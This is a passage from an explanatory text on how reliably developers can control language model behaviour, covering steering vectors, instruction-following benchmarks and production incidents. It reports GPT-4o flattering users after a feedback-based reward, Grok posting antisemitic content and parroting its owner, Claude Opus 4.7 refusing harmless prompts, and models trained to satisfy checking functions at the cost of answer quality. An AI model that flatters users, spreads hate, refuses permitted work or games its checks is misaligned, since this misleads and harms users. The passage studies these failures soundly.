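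High coverage doesn't imply good calibration. In the same study, two of the image generators tested, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation of their images was almost unrelated to the level requested in the prompt, with correlations below 0.1. A user could eventually get any level of saturation, but couldn't control it through the prompt.

Even with full access to the model, the experiments used ordinary decoding, so some of these failures are product-level. Constraining decoding with a grammar could force a string of exactly seven characters or a number that ends in an even digit, but not formality, because no set of rules about tokens defines it.

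### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees apply only to the chosen requests, starting prompts and scorer. The researchers checked by hand that some prompt could produce the formality levels they asked for, including 0 and 1. So when a model failed, it was able to write the required text, but the standard request didn't bring it out. This is consistent with the findings of Bhargava and colleagues, whose search could use any tokens.

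The prompts also had flaws that a model might copy. In the word-length task, the example for an average of 10 letters was "Stop redistribution!", but its two words have 4 and 14 letters, an average of 9. Better examples might have raised the scores.

The formality results depend on a single scorer, whose scores are debatable. It scored "wow i'm so tired of this weather" at 12.27% formality and "i'm really fed up with the rain today" at 25.24%. Many people would struggle to say which is more formal, so part of the measured error may come from distinctions that the model had no way to predict.

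All the language models were small, and a current commercial model might do much better. The starting prompts were unrelated to formality, which made the task easier than a real application in which the earlier text makes the requested level of formality less likely. The contract company would have to run the test on its own contracts and instructions. The company would then learn how often a requested property is attainable, provided it has a scorer it trusts for that property.

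### Adding a direction to the model's activations

A developer who has the model's weights can also intervene inside the model. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model generates text, without changing the weights. It is based on the observation that some concepts, such as sentiment or refusal, correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations.

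The simplest way to find such a direction is to compare averages. Suppose the contract company wants more cautious summaries. It collects 72 cautious summaries and 72 ordinary ones, runs them all through the model, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector $w$ is the average for the cautious texts minus the average for the ordinary ones:

$w = \mathrm{mean}(h^{+}) - \mathrm{mean}(h^{-})$

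When the model writes a new summary, the software replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + s\,w$, where $s$ is the strength. Raising $s$ should make the summary more cautious, and a negative $s$ should make it less so. Much of steering's appeal is this adjustable strength, since a prompt has no comparable setting.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this and other steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Each method had to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which a low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give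 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives 0.

Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which the researchers developed themselves, averaged 0.543, and the simple difference of means only 0.239. Three kinds of fine-tuning scored between ReFT-r1 and prompting, at 0.615 to 0.741. On the larger model, prompting rose to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 did no better than on the smaller one. Increasing the strength of any steering method made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

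A direction that identifies a concept well may still be useless for producing it. Another method in the comparison, a linear probe, looks for the direction that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. It recognised concepts slightly better than a prompted language model, scoring 0.940 against 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same direction scored 0.098 when used as a steering vector.

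Sparse autoencoders also did badly in this comparison, averaging 0.165. These are separate networks that learn to break activations down into many features, which researchers can then label and use for steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that the benchmark had underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and label the features, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself had scored well below prompting.

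### Why a steering vector can backfire

An average score doesn't show how much a steering vector's effect varies from one prompt to the next. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of training prompt. All seven types moved the model in the intended direction on average, but in individual cases the vectors often had the opposite effect. For the contract company, this would mean that a vector meant to make summaries more cautious makes some of them bolder.

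Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), examined the causes of this unreliability in the open-weight model Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each pair of training examples, one with the behaviour and one without, gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The average represents the individual differences well if they point roughly the same way, but if they point in many directions, they largely cancel out and it represents few of them. Vectors worked more reliably for behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions, and for those whose examples with and without the behaviour were further apart along the steering direction.

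A developer can measure both properties before using a vector, and so spot one that may be unreliable. Braun suspects that unreliable vectors fail because the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a single straight direction, in which case collecting more examples wouldn't help much. The seven types of training prompt produced vectors that had different directions but performed about equally well, which supports this explanation.

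### Newer steering methods against a plain prompt

An ordinary steering vector is also applied with the same strength at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering and studies how a successful prompt changes the activations. It finds that popular steering methods don't imitate these changes well, and that choosing a separate strength for each token brings them closer. The paper's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), estimates that strength from the activations. PSR compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and at giving models a persona. Prompting was still better on IFEval, a test of explicit instructions, because some instructions were too complex for a single direction to represent.

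A broader test in October 2026 was less favourable to steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma-2 models. They measured how strongly each method expressed the intended concept, as well as its side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall.

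They also applied methods trained on English to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model. Concept gain and loss of relevance are changes from the unsteered model, on the same scale of 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained in the other languages.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Improvement kept |
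|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| PSR on all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

Answers produced with PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompted answers, but in English they strayed from the question about four times as much. The simple difference of means was worse than prompting in every column. In other languages it added as much of the concept as in English, but relevance fell more than twice as much. A developer who checked only for the concept would miss this drop in relevance.

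The overall comparison gives eleven side effects equal weight, but few developers would. Someone writing a game character may want a very strong personality and not care how well the model does math, so PSR could suit them better than a prompt. The contract company needs summaries that are cautious but still answer the question, so a prompt looks like the better choice. Side effects aren't always harmful, since very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities.

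Yang and colleagues suggest that prompting does well because it uses the model's existing ability to follow instructions. If so, prompting's lead could grow as post-training improves, and the jump in its score between the two Gemma models in AxBench fits that explanation. But two small models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and both studies used language models to judge most of the answers.

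Customers of closed models can't apply steering themselves, because it needs access to the activations. They probably lose little when they want to add a concept or a style, since prompting did about as well or better in most of these tests. Steering also can't replace constrained decoding. It makes some kinds of text more likely, but a wrong token remains possible at every step, so even a vector that strongly favoured JSON couldn't guarantee valid JSON.

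## How reliably models follow explicit instructions

Prompting, unlike steering, is open to every developer. The contract company's prompt contains three instructions: list three risks, use JSON, and stay under 50 words. Constrained decoding can guarantee the JSON and the number of entries, but most other instructions depend on the model to follow them. Researchers can measure how often it does, because a short program can check many instructions without human judgement.

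### How a program scores an answer

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, made this kind of test popular. It has about 540 prompts, each an ordinary task with one to three added instructions, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. The instructions come from 25 templates, each with a short function that returns pass or fail. Researchers usually report two scores, as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) does. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions that the answers satisfy, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose answers satisfy every instruction. If the contract software gets three risks in valid JSON, but the answer fails the length instruction because it has 60 words, it scores 67% at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level.

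The check can also be strict or loose. A strict check tests the exact output, while a loose one first removes the opening and closing lines and some font markup, so that an opening line like "Here are three risks" doesn't make an otherwise correct answer fail.

By 2025 IFEval had become too easy. Many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion weights. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates, learning those particular instructions better than the general skill. The team wrote 58 new templates, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to unpublished prompts from real users. On this new benchmark, IFBench, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Scores have since risen a lot. By mid-2026, Grok 4.3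 led the ranking in *IFBench* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%.

Training a model to score higher on instruction following can make its answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning, with the checking functions as the reward. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the general quality of answers. The researchers give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models write a usable recipe but break the rule, while models trained this way tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe, because the checking function tests only the rule.

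*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap with a benchmark that also scores content. A model has to write a document, and most of the score depends on whether the text covers what the prompt requires. A program checks the formal instructions, and another language model judges the rest. In most of the 784 tasks, the model gets an outline and each instruction applies to one section, while the remaining tasks have no outline and every instruction applies to the whole document. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for seven of the models tested.

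| Model | Instructions for single sections | Instructions for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

These are among the newest published scores, although the main comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra. The best models score close to the maximum when each instruction has its own section. They do much worse on instructions that apply to the whole document, even though those tasks contain far fewer instructions in total.

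The last row is a little suspicious, however. GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model, does far worse than GPT-5.5 on single sections, yet the two score the same on whole documents. Something other than ability may be lowering the stronger models' scores there, possibly the judge, which reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels (1 would be perfect agreement). *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier work in which results depended heavily on the scorer. When answers had to satisfy ten instructions at once, a judge model passed 65.7% of them and a program passed only 21.3%.

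### Many instructions at once

Suppose the contract company's system prompt grows to 100 instructions, and the model follows each of them 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that an answer satisfies all 100 is

$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$

Nearly two-thirds of the answers would break at least one instruction. For 90% of the answers to follow every instruction, the company would need a model that follows each one about 99.9% of the time.

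*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must include a list of given words, such as "customer" and "revenue". Each word counts as one instruction. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68%. According to Kutomanov's review, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early on. With 150 to 200 instructions, models were noticeably more likely to miss those near the end of the list.

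A year later, these limits were much higher. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI applications, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. The older models gave roughly the same results as before, but the newest ones included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to miss words at around 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of the words at 5,000 and sometimes refused to answer, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of harmless words. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used up its output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

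Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, and the results haven't been peer-reviewed. Still, a jump from 68% to 100% is too large to be chance. It is less clear whether the result applies to other instructions, because here the model can deal with the words one at a time. A word already in the report stays there whatever the model writes next.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tests instructions that are harder to combine. One prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Each request contains one to twelve instructions, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. GPT-5.5, which could include thousands of words in a report, satisfied all the instructions less than half the time once there were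 seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six instructions, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Two things happen as the number grows. The model follows each instruction less often, and it has more of them to get right. On average across the models, the share of single instructions followed was close to

$72.0\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$

for a request with $k$ instructions. With eight instructions, this gives 41%, but only 5.7% of the answers satisfied all eight. Instructions that the model must keep track of throughout the answer, such as exact counts, suffered most. Including a required word or avoiding a forbidden one hardly got harder.

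### When failures aren't independent

If failures were independent and every instruction had the same 41% chance of being followed, all eight would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. The actual rate was 5.7%, mainly because the 41% is an average over very different models and instructions. For example, if one model follows 90% of instructions and another follows none, their average is 45%, and $0.45^8$ is about 0.2%. But the first model follows all eight 43% of the time, so the average success rate across the two models is about 21%. Multiplying an average rate from a leaderboard can therefore give a developer an estimate that is far off. A better estimate needs the chosen model's rates on the actual instructions.

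Vasileva found that failures on different instructions were nearly independent within each model. The average correlation between two instructions was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. The correlation was higher, reaching about 0.5, for instructions that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, if the contract company asks for exactly three sentences and also specifies the first letter of each one, an extra sentence breaks both rules.

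Some failures break several instructions in a request at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 42.1% of all instructions and got 39.4% of all requests completely right, so it must often have followed either all of a request's instructions or none of them. It left out the required tags around its answer about half the time. In those cases the program checked the full response, including any reasoning the model had written there, which could easily break several instructions together. A refusal or an answer that hits the length limit has the same effect.

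These patterns matter because the same success rate for single instructions can produce very different shares of perfect answers. In the example with 100 instructions at 99%, if the only failures were refusals in one answer out of 100, each failing every instruction at once, 99% of the answers would be perfect. If each instruction failed in a different answer, none would be perfect. If failures were independent, 37% would be perfect, and Vasileva's correlations suggest that a varied set of instructions would usually be closer to this than to either extreme.

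Instructions can also contradict each other, and then no model can follow them all. When a prompt banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone", the models in Vasileva's test often included the word and never avoided the letter. A system prompt that several people have added to over two years could contain such contradictions without the company knowing.

The agent instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark based on real applications, average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. According to Kutomanov, even the best model tested met every requirement in fewer than 30% of them. A model can score this low while following most individual requirements. If it followed each of 12 independent requirements 90% of the time, it would get everything right in only 28% of cases. Kutomanov also describes a test by Eliav in which five models almost always broke at least one rule once they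 had 80 to follow. A success rate of about 94% per rule would be enough to explain this.

### Exact length

Models have difficulty writing an exact number of words, although the count is easy to check. A model generates one token at a time and has no separate counter. To stop after exactly 50 words, it has to work out how many it has written from the text so far, which is harder because a token isn't always a whole word. It also has to plan ahead so that the last sentence ends on the fiftieth word.

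Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on this. They took 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including summaries, answers to questions and stories, and combined each with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese). Each length came in three versions, "equal to", "at most" and "at least", which made 10,800 prompts. They defined the length deviation as

$LD = \dfrac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{constraint}}}{L_{\text{constraint}}}$

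and converted it into a score. For "equal to", the score is $100\,e^{5 \cdot LD}$ if the answer is too short and $100\,e^{-2 \cdot LD}$ if it is too long. An answer of 55 words instead of 50 scores 82, while one of 45 words scores 61. The formula penalises short answers more because a user can cut surplus text more easily than add what is missing.

Only three models averaged 60 or more for exact lengths: o3-mini with 75.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode with 61.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 60.0. An answer scores 60 if it is 10% too short or 26% too long. Most models did reasonably well on short texts but got sharply worse beyond a certain length. They also did worse on summaries and with long inputs. In further tests, the models couldn't accurately estimate how many words they had already written.

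The contract company's instruction is much easier to follow because it sets an upper limit and asks for a short text. On "at most" instructions, 19 of the 26 models scored above 90, and o3-mini reached 99.5. If the company wrote "exactly 50 words" instead, it would get many more failures for very little benefit.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, and better reasoning may have helped since. A reasoning model can write a draft, number the words and correct the draft before it answers, which may be why o3-mini did so well. But producing an exact length was still an active research problem in March 2026, when *LARFT* (2026) proposed a training method for it and used LIFEBench to measure progress. In Vasileva's test, counting was among the skills that declined most as instructions accumulated. Models often came close, for example with 48 words instead of 50, but a program that requires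 an exact count will still reject the output.

Full control of decoding helps only a little with exact word counts. A developer with an open-weight model could count the words outside the model, block the end token until word 50 and then force it. The count would be right every time, but the text might stop mid-sentence. The model has to plan ahead to finish its last sentence at exactly word 50, so this failure lies mostly in the model.

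### The same instruction in other words

Small changes to a length limit can also affect whether a model follows it. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the word limit in 48 prompts in steps of ten. With the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers fail.

They then applied the idea to all of IFEval. For each of the 541 prompts, another model wrote nine variants. Three rephrased the prompt, three added an unrelated instruction, and three slightly changed the requirement or the task. For example, a prompt for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep might become a request for a "blog-style article", gain an instruction about blank lines between paragraphs, or ask for around 450 words. A model got credit for a prompt only if it passed the original and all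 nine variants.

GPT-5, the best of the 46 models, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the full sets of ten, a relative drop of 18.3%. The weakest, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Rewording lowered the pass rate less than the other changes did, although these figures are often cited as evidence that models can't cope with it. GPT-5 passed 90.4% on the original and the three rephrased versions together, 88.7% with the three changed requirements, and 86.5% with the three added instructions. The versions with changed requirements or added instructions are partly different tasks, and some of them are harder.

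Some drop is also inevitable when a model has to pass ten tests instead of one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that, so its failures must be concentrated in certain prompts. This helps developers, because a consistently difficult instruction is much easier to find in testing and replace than one that fails at random.

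Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding wherever they could, so the variation comes mainly from the weights rather than from sampling. More reasoning usually helped, though not for every model. Training on similar sets of variants also helped one small model, but training on general instructions made it slightly worse.

Two small Qwen models rated their confidence from 0 to 9 before answering, but the ratings separated later successes from failures hardly better than chance. They scored 0.55 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations did better, at about 0.76. The activations therefore contained some information about coming failures that the ratings didn't, but only a developer with access to the weights could use it.

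### The same task again

Many companies now use language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by searching the web, running code or changing records in a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it again. The team, from Princeton University, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on every task from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, and the team used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors.

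The consistency score for each task is $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are predictable. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs.

Consistency was low for all the models, and the latest ones weren't reliably better. Agents often completed a task on one run and failed it on another. They usually chose similar kinds of actions each time but took them in a different order. The number of tokens they used also varied a lot, so a company couldn't predict what a run would cost. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that large models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

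Part of this variation comes from the products. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models ran with their default settings, and the batch effects described earlier still applied because the servers were commercial. In an agent, one different token may lead to a different search, which returns different pages, and by the tenth step the two runs may have little in common. The study can't show how much consistency a deterministic server would restore.

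How well the agents handled rephrased requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", varied widely between models. They coped much better with technical faults. Most performed nearly as well as before when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, or renamed database fields. An agent can see from an error message that something is wrong, whereas it gets no such warning from a rephrased request.

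### Asking for chance or variety

Sometimes a developer wants answers to differ, as when a game character should say "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half. The model only supplies probabilities, and the random choice happens in decoding. For an even split at a temperature of 1, the model would have to give each word a probability of exactly 50%. Post-training tends to make the split less even, because it narrows the range of what the model is likely to write. If "heads" gets 80%, the character says it four times out of five at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature of 0.

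Each request also starts from scratch, so the model has no record that its last ten answers were all "heads". The accidental variation on a busy server can't replace proper randomness, as the 992-to-8 split in the answers about Feynman showed. The simple solution is to have the model call a random-number tool, or to generate the number in ordinary code and put it in the prompt. For varied stories or names, the software can pick a theme or a first letter at random in the same way.

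### Which failures are shrinking

The newer results on IFScale and IFBench show that models have improved fastest at instructions they can follow one by one. Some of the improvement on IFBench may come from training on similar instructions, because Pyatkin and colleagues published a training set along with the test. Goldstein and colleagues found that training on that set hardly improved results on their own benchmark. Such training is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since newer models also do better on other tests.

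Models are also getting better at following several different instructions at once, though from a lower level. In Vasileva's results, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell below half at two simultaneous instructions, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at three, Claude Opus 4.7 at six and GPT-5.5 at seven. If instructions fail independently, a small improvement on each one can make progress on combinations look sudden. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time follows all seven in 48% of cases, while one that follows each 98% of the time does so in 87%.

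The agents' consistency has improved much less. Across models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in overall reliability on the airline tasks and almost none on the research tasks, although accuracy rose considerably. The agents' stated confidence now matches their average success rate better than it used to. But an agent can match its average by reporting the same confidence on every task, which wouldn't help a company decide which runs to check. On the research tasks, the agents' ability to distinguish their successful runs from their failed ones hasn't clearly improved, and it has declined in some of the newest models.

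Average accuracy can't show these differences. In the study by Dong and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original IFEval prompts, but seventh when models had to pass all ten versions of each prompt. A company choosing from the original ranking would have overlooked one of the more dependable models.

The contract company can measure the difference by running each of its 200 old contracts through the model five times. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 answers (95%) follow every instruction. If the 50 failures all come from the same ten contracts, the model succeeds every time on the other 190, and the company can look for what those ten have in common. If each failure comes from a different contract, the model succeeds every time on only 150, and there may be no pattern to find.

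## When developers cannot get the behaviour they want from their own models

The contract company can identify which contracts cause failures, but it can't retrain the model or change the servers that run it. The companies that build the models can do both, so a restricted API can't explain unwanted behaviour in their own products. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI all got behaviour they didn't want. The causes ranged from a compiler bug to a reward used in training, and the closer a cause was to the weights, the less precisely the developer could identify it.

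### Three bugs in the servers that ran Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic wants the same quality from every server, which is difficult because it runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three overlapping bugs caused the worse answers.

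One was a routing error. From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this happened to 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message, so some people repeatedly got bad responses while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

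Another bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on the TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The last bug was in decoding. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had already noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, when greedy decoding should always pick it. The model computed its probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Steps run at different precision could rank different tokens highest, and the most likely token could then be missing from the candidates.

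The engineers worked around this. On 26 August 2025 they installed what they took to be a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. Any errors should have affected only very unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations the method returned completely wrong results. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether the debugging tools were on.

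Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty setting and switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient. The repairs didn't change the model's weights, so these were product-level failures. But they don't support Rosenblat's complaint about APIs, because Anthropic already had every control that Rosenblat wants providers to make available.

Finding the bugs still took weeks. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Customers of closed models rarely get to compare the same model on different companies' servers, but Claude's customers could. The faulty setting and the decoding bug didn't affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so a customer who sent the same prompts to Amazon and to Anthropic's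 own API might have seen that the servers were at fault and not the model.

### Grok's instructions and Grok's weights

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. Its owner, Elon Musk, had complained that it parroted established media, and in early July 2025 xAI changed its system prompt. As Fortune (2025) reported, the new instructions were to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about a user's surname and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

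MIRI and others present that line as the trigger, but xAI blamed different text after its own investigation. According to the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of 7 July accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered.

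xAI identified three passages in Grok's instructions, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The first described Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend the politically correct. The second was an instruction to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. The third read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." In a thread full of hateful posts, following the third instruction meant reflecting a hateful tone, and xAI found that Grok prioritised matching the earlier posts over responding responsibly. Some of those replies might have passed a test of instruction following.

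xAI and its owner disagreed about what this meant. The company said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a statement quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. On the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". His post appears in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), along with his prediction that the next foundation model would be much better. He had also blamed Grok for being too compliant with users, and then a fault in the system prompt, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*.

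Both may be right, because they were talking about different problems. xAI's ablations changed the instructions and left the weights alone, so if xAI reported them accurately, the outburst was a product-level failure. Musk wanted something harder, a Grok that would be blunt and sceptical of the media without being bigoted, and he couldn't find a prompt that produced it. That suggests the problem lay in the weights, since another model might respond quite differently to the same prompt. But a few hours of trying is weak evidence that no such prompt exists.

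### What a system prompt can repair

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, warned on 9 July, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts, that a real fix would probably require retraining. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes her calling filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". She suspected that an early version of Grok 4 was responsible, which xAI's account doesn't support, but her view of the patches proved more accurate.

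A week later xAI was patching Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found jokes about the earlier "MechaHitler" failure. When users asked what it thought about something, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and tried to agree with them. xAI again changed the prompts, as Willison (2025) recorded. It instructed Grok to form its own view instead of adopting those of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also instructed Grok not to trust or search for outside sources about its own identity, and soon added the words "even when asked".

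A system prompt is useful in an emergency because changing it requires no training. But a new rule covers only the situations developers have thought of, and xAI wrote its rule about surnames because users had already found the problem. Each rule also adds to the instructions the model has to follow at once, and it can have side effects, as the line about tone did. The weights don't change, so anyone who runs them with a different system prompt may get the old behaviour back.

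The model may also fail to follow the instruction. ChatGPT used the em dash (—) so often that many readers took it as a sign of machine-written text. It kept using em dashes even when users told it to stop, and OpenAI could not fix the problem for some time, according to *OpenAI says it's fixed ChatGPT's em dash problem*. On 14 November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions, a setting for lasting preferences. The same request in an ordinary message might still fail, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* (2025).

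Altman didn't say in his post what had caused the habit or what OpenAI had changed. The habit was probably in the weights, from pretraining or post-training, but OpenAI could have removed the dashes without changing the weights. It controls ChatGPT's decoding, so it could have masked every token containing a dash whenever a user asked. Ignoring the instruction was therefore a product-level failure caused by a model-level habit, much like the friendly opening that broke the contract company's JSON.

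With a mask blocking em dashes, ChatGPT couldn't have correctly quoted a sentence containing one, and it might have put hyphens in the same places. These drawbacks are reasons to prefer a model that follows the request as intended, but OpenAI apparently found that harder to achieve than a working ban.

### How user feedback made ChatGPT flatter people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and recent information. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage such behaviour, so the company had specified what it wanted and still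 did not get it.

The problem arose in post-training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and decides how much weight each one gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

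A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen without either of them breaking. Let the total reward be

$R = w\,r_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{users}}$

where $w$ is the weight of the main signal. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the users' signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If $w$ is 0.8, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If $w$ drops to 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The switch happens at a weight of about 57%. Below that, training rewards flattery in every conversation where the scores look like these, and a slight preference in the reward can grow into a firm habit.

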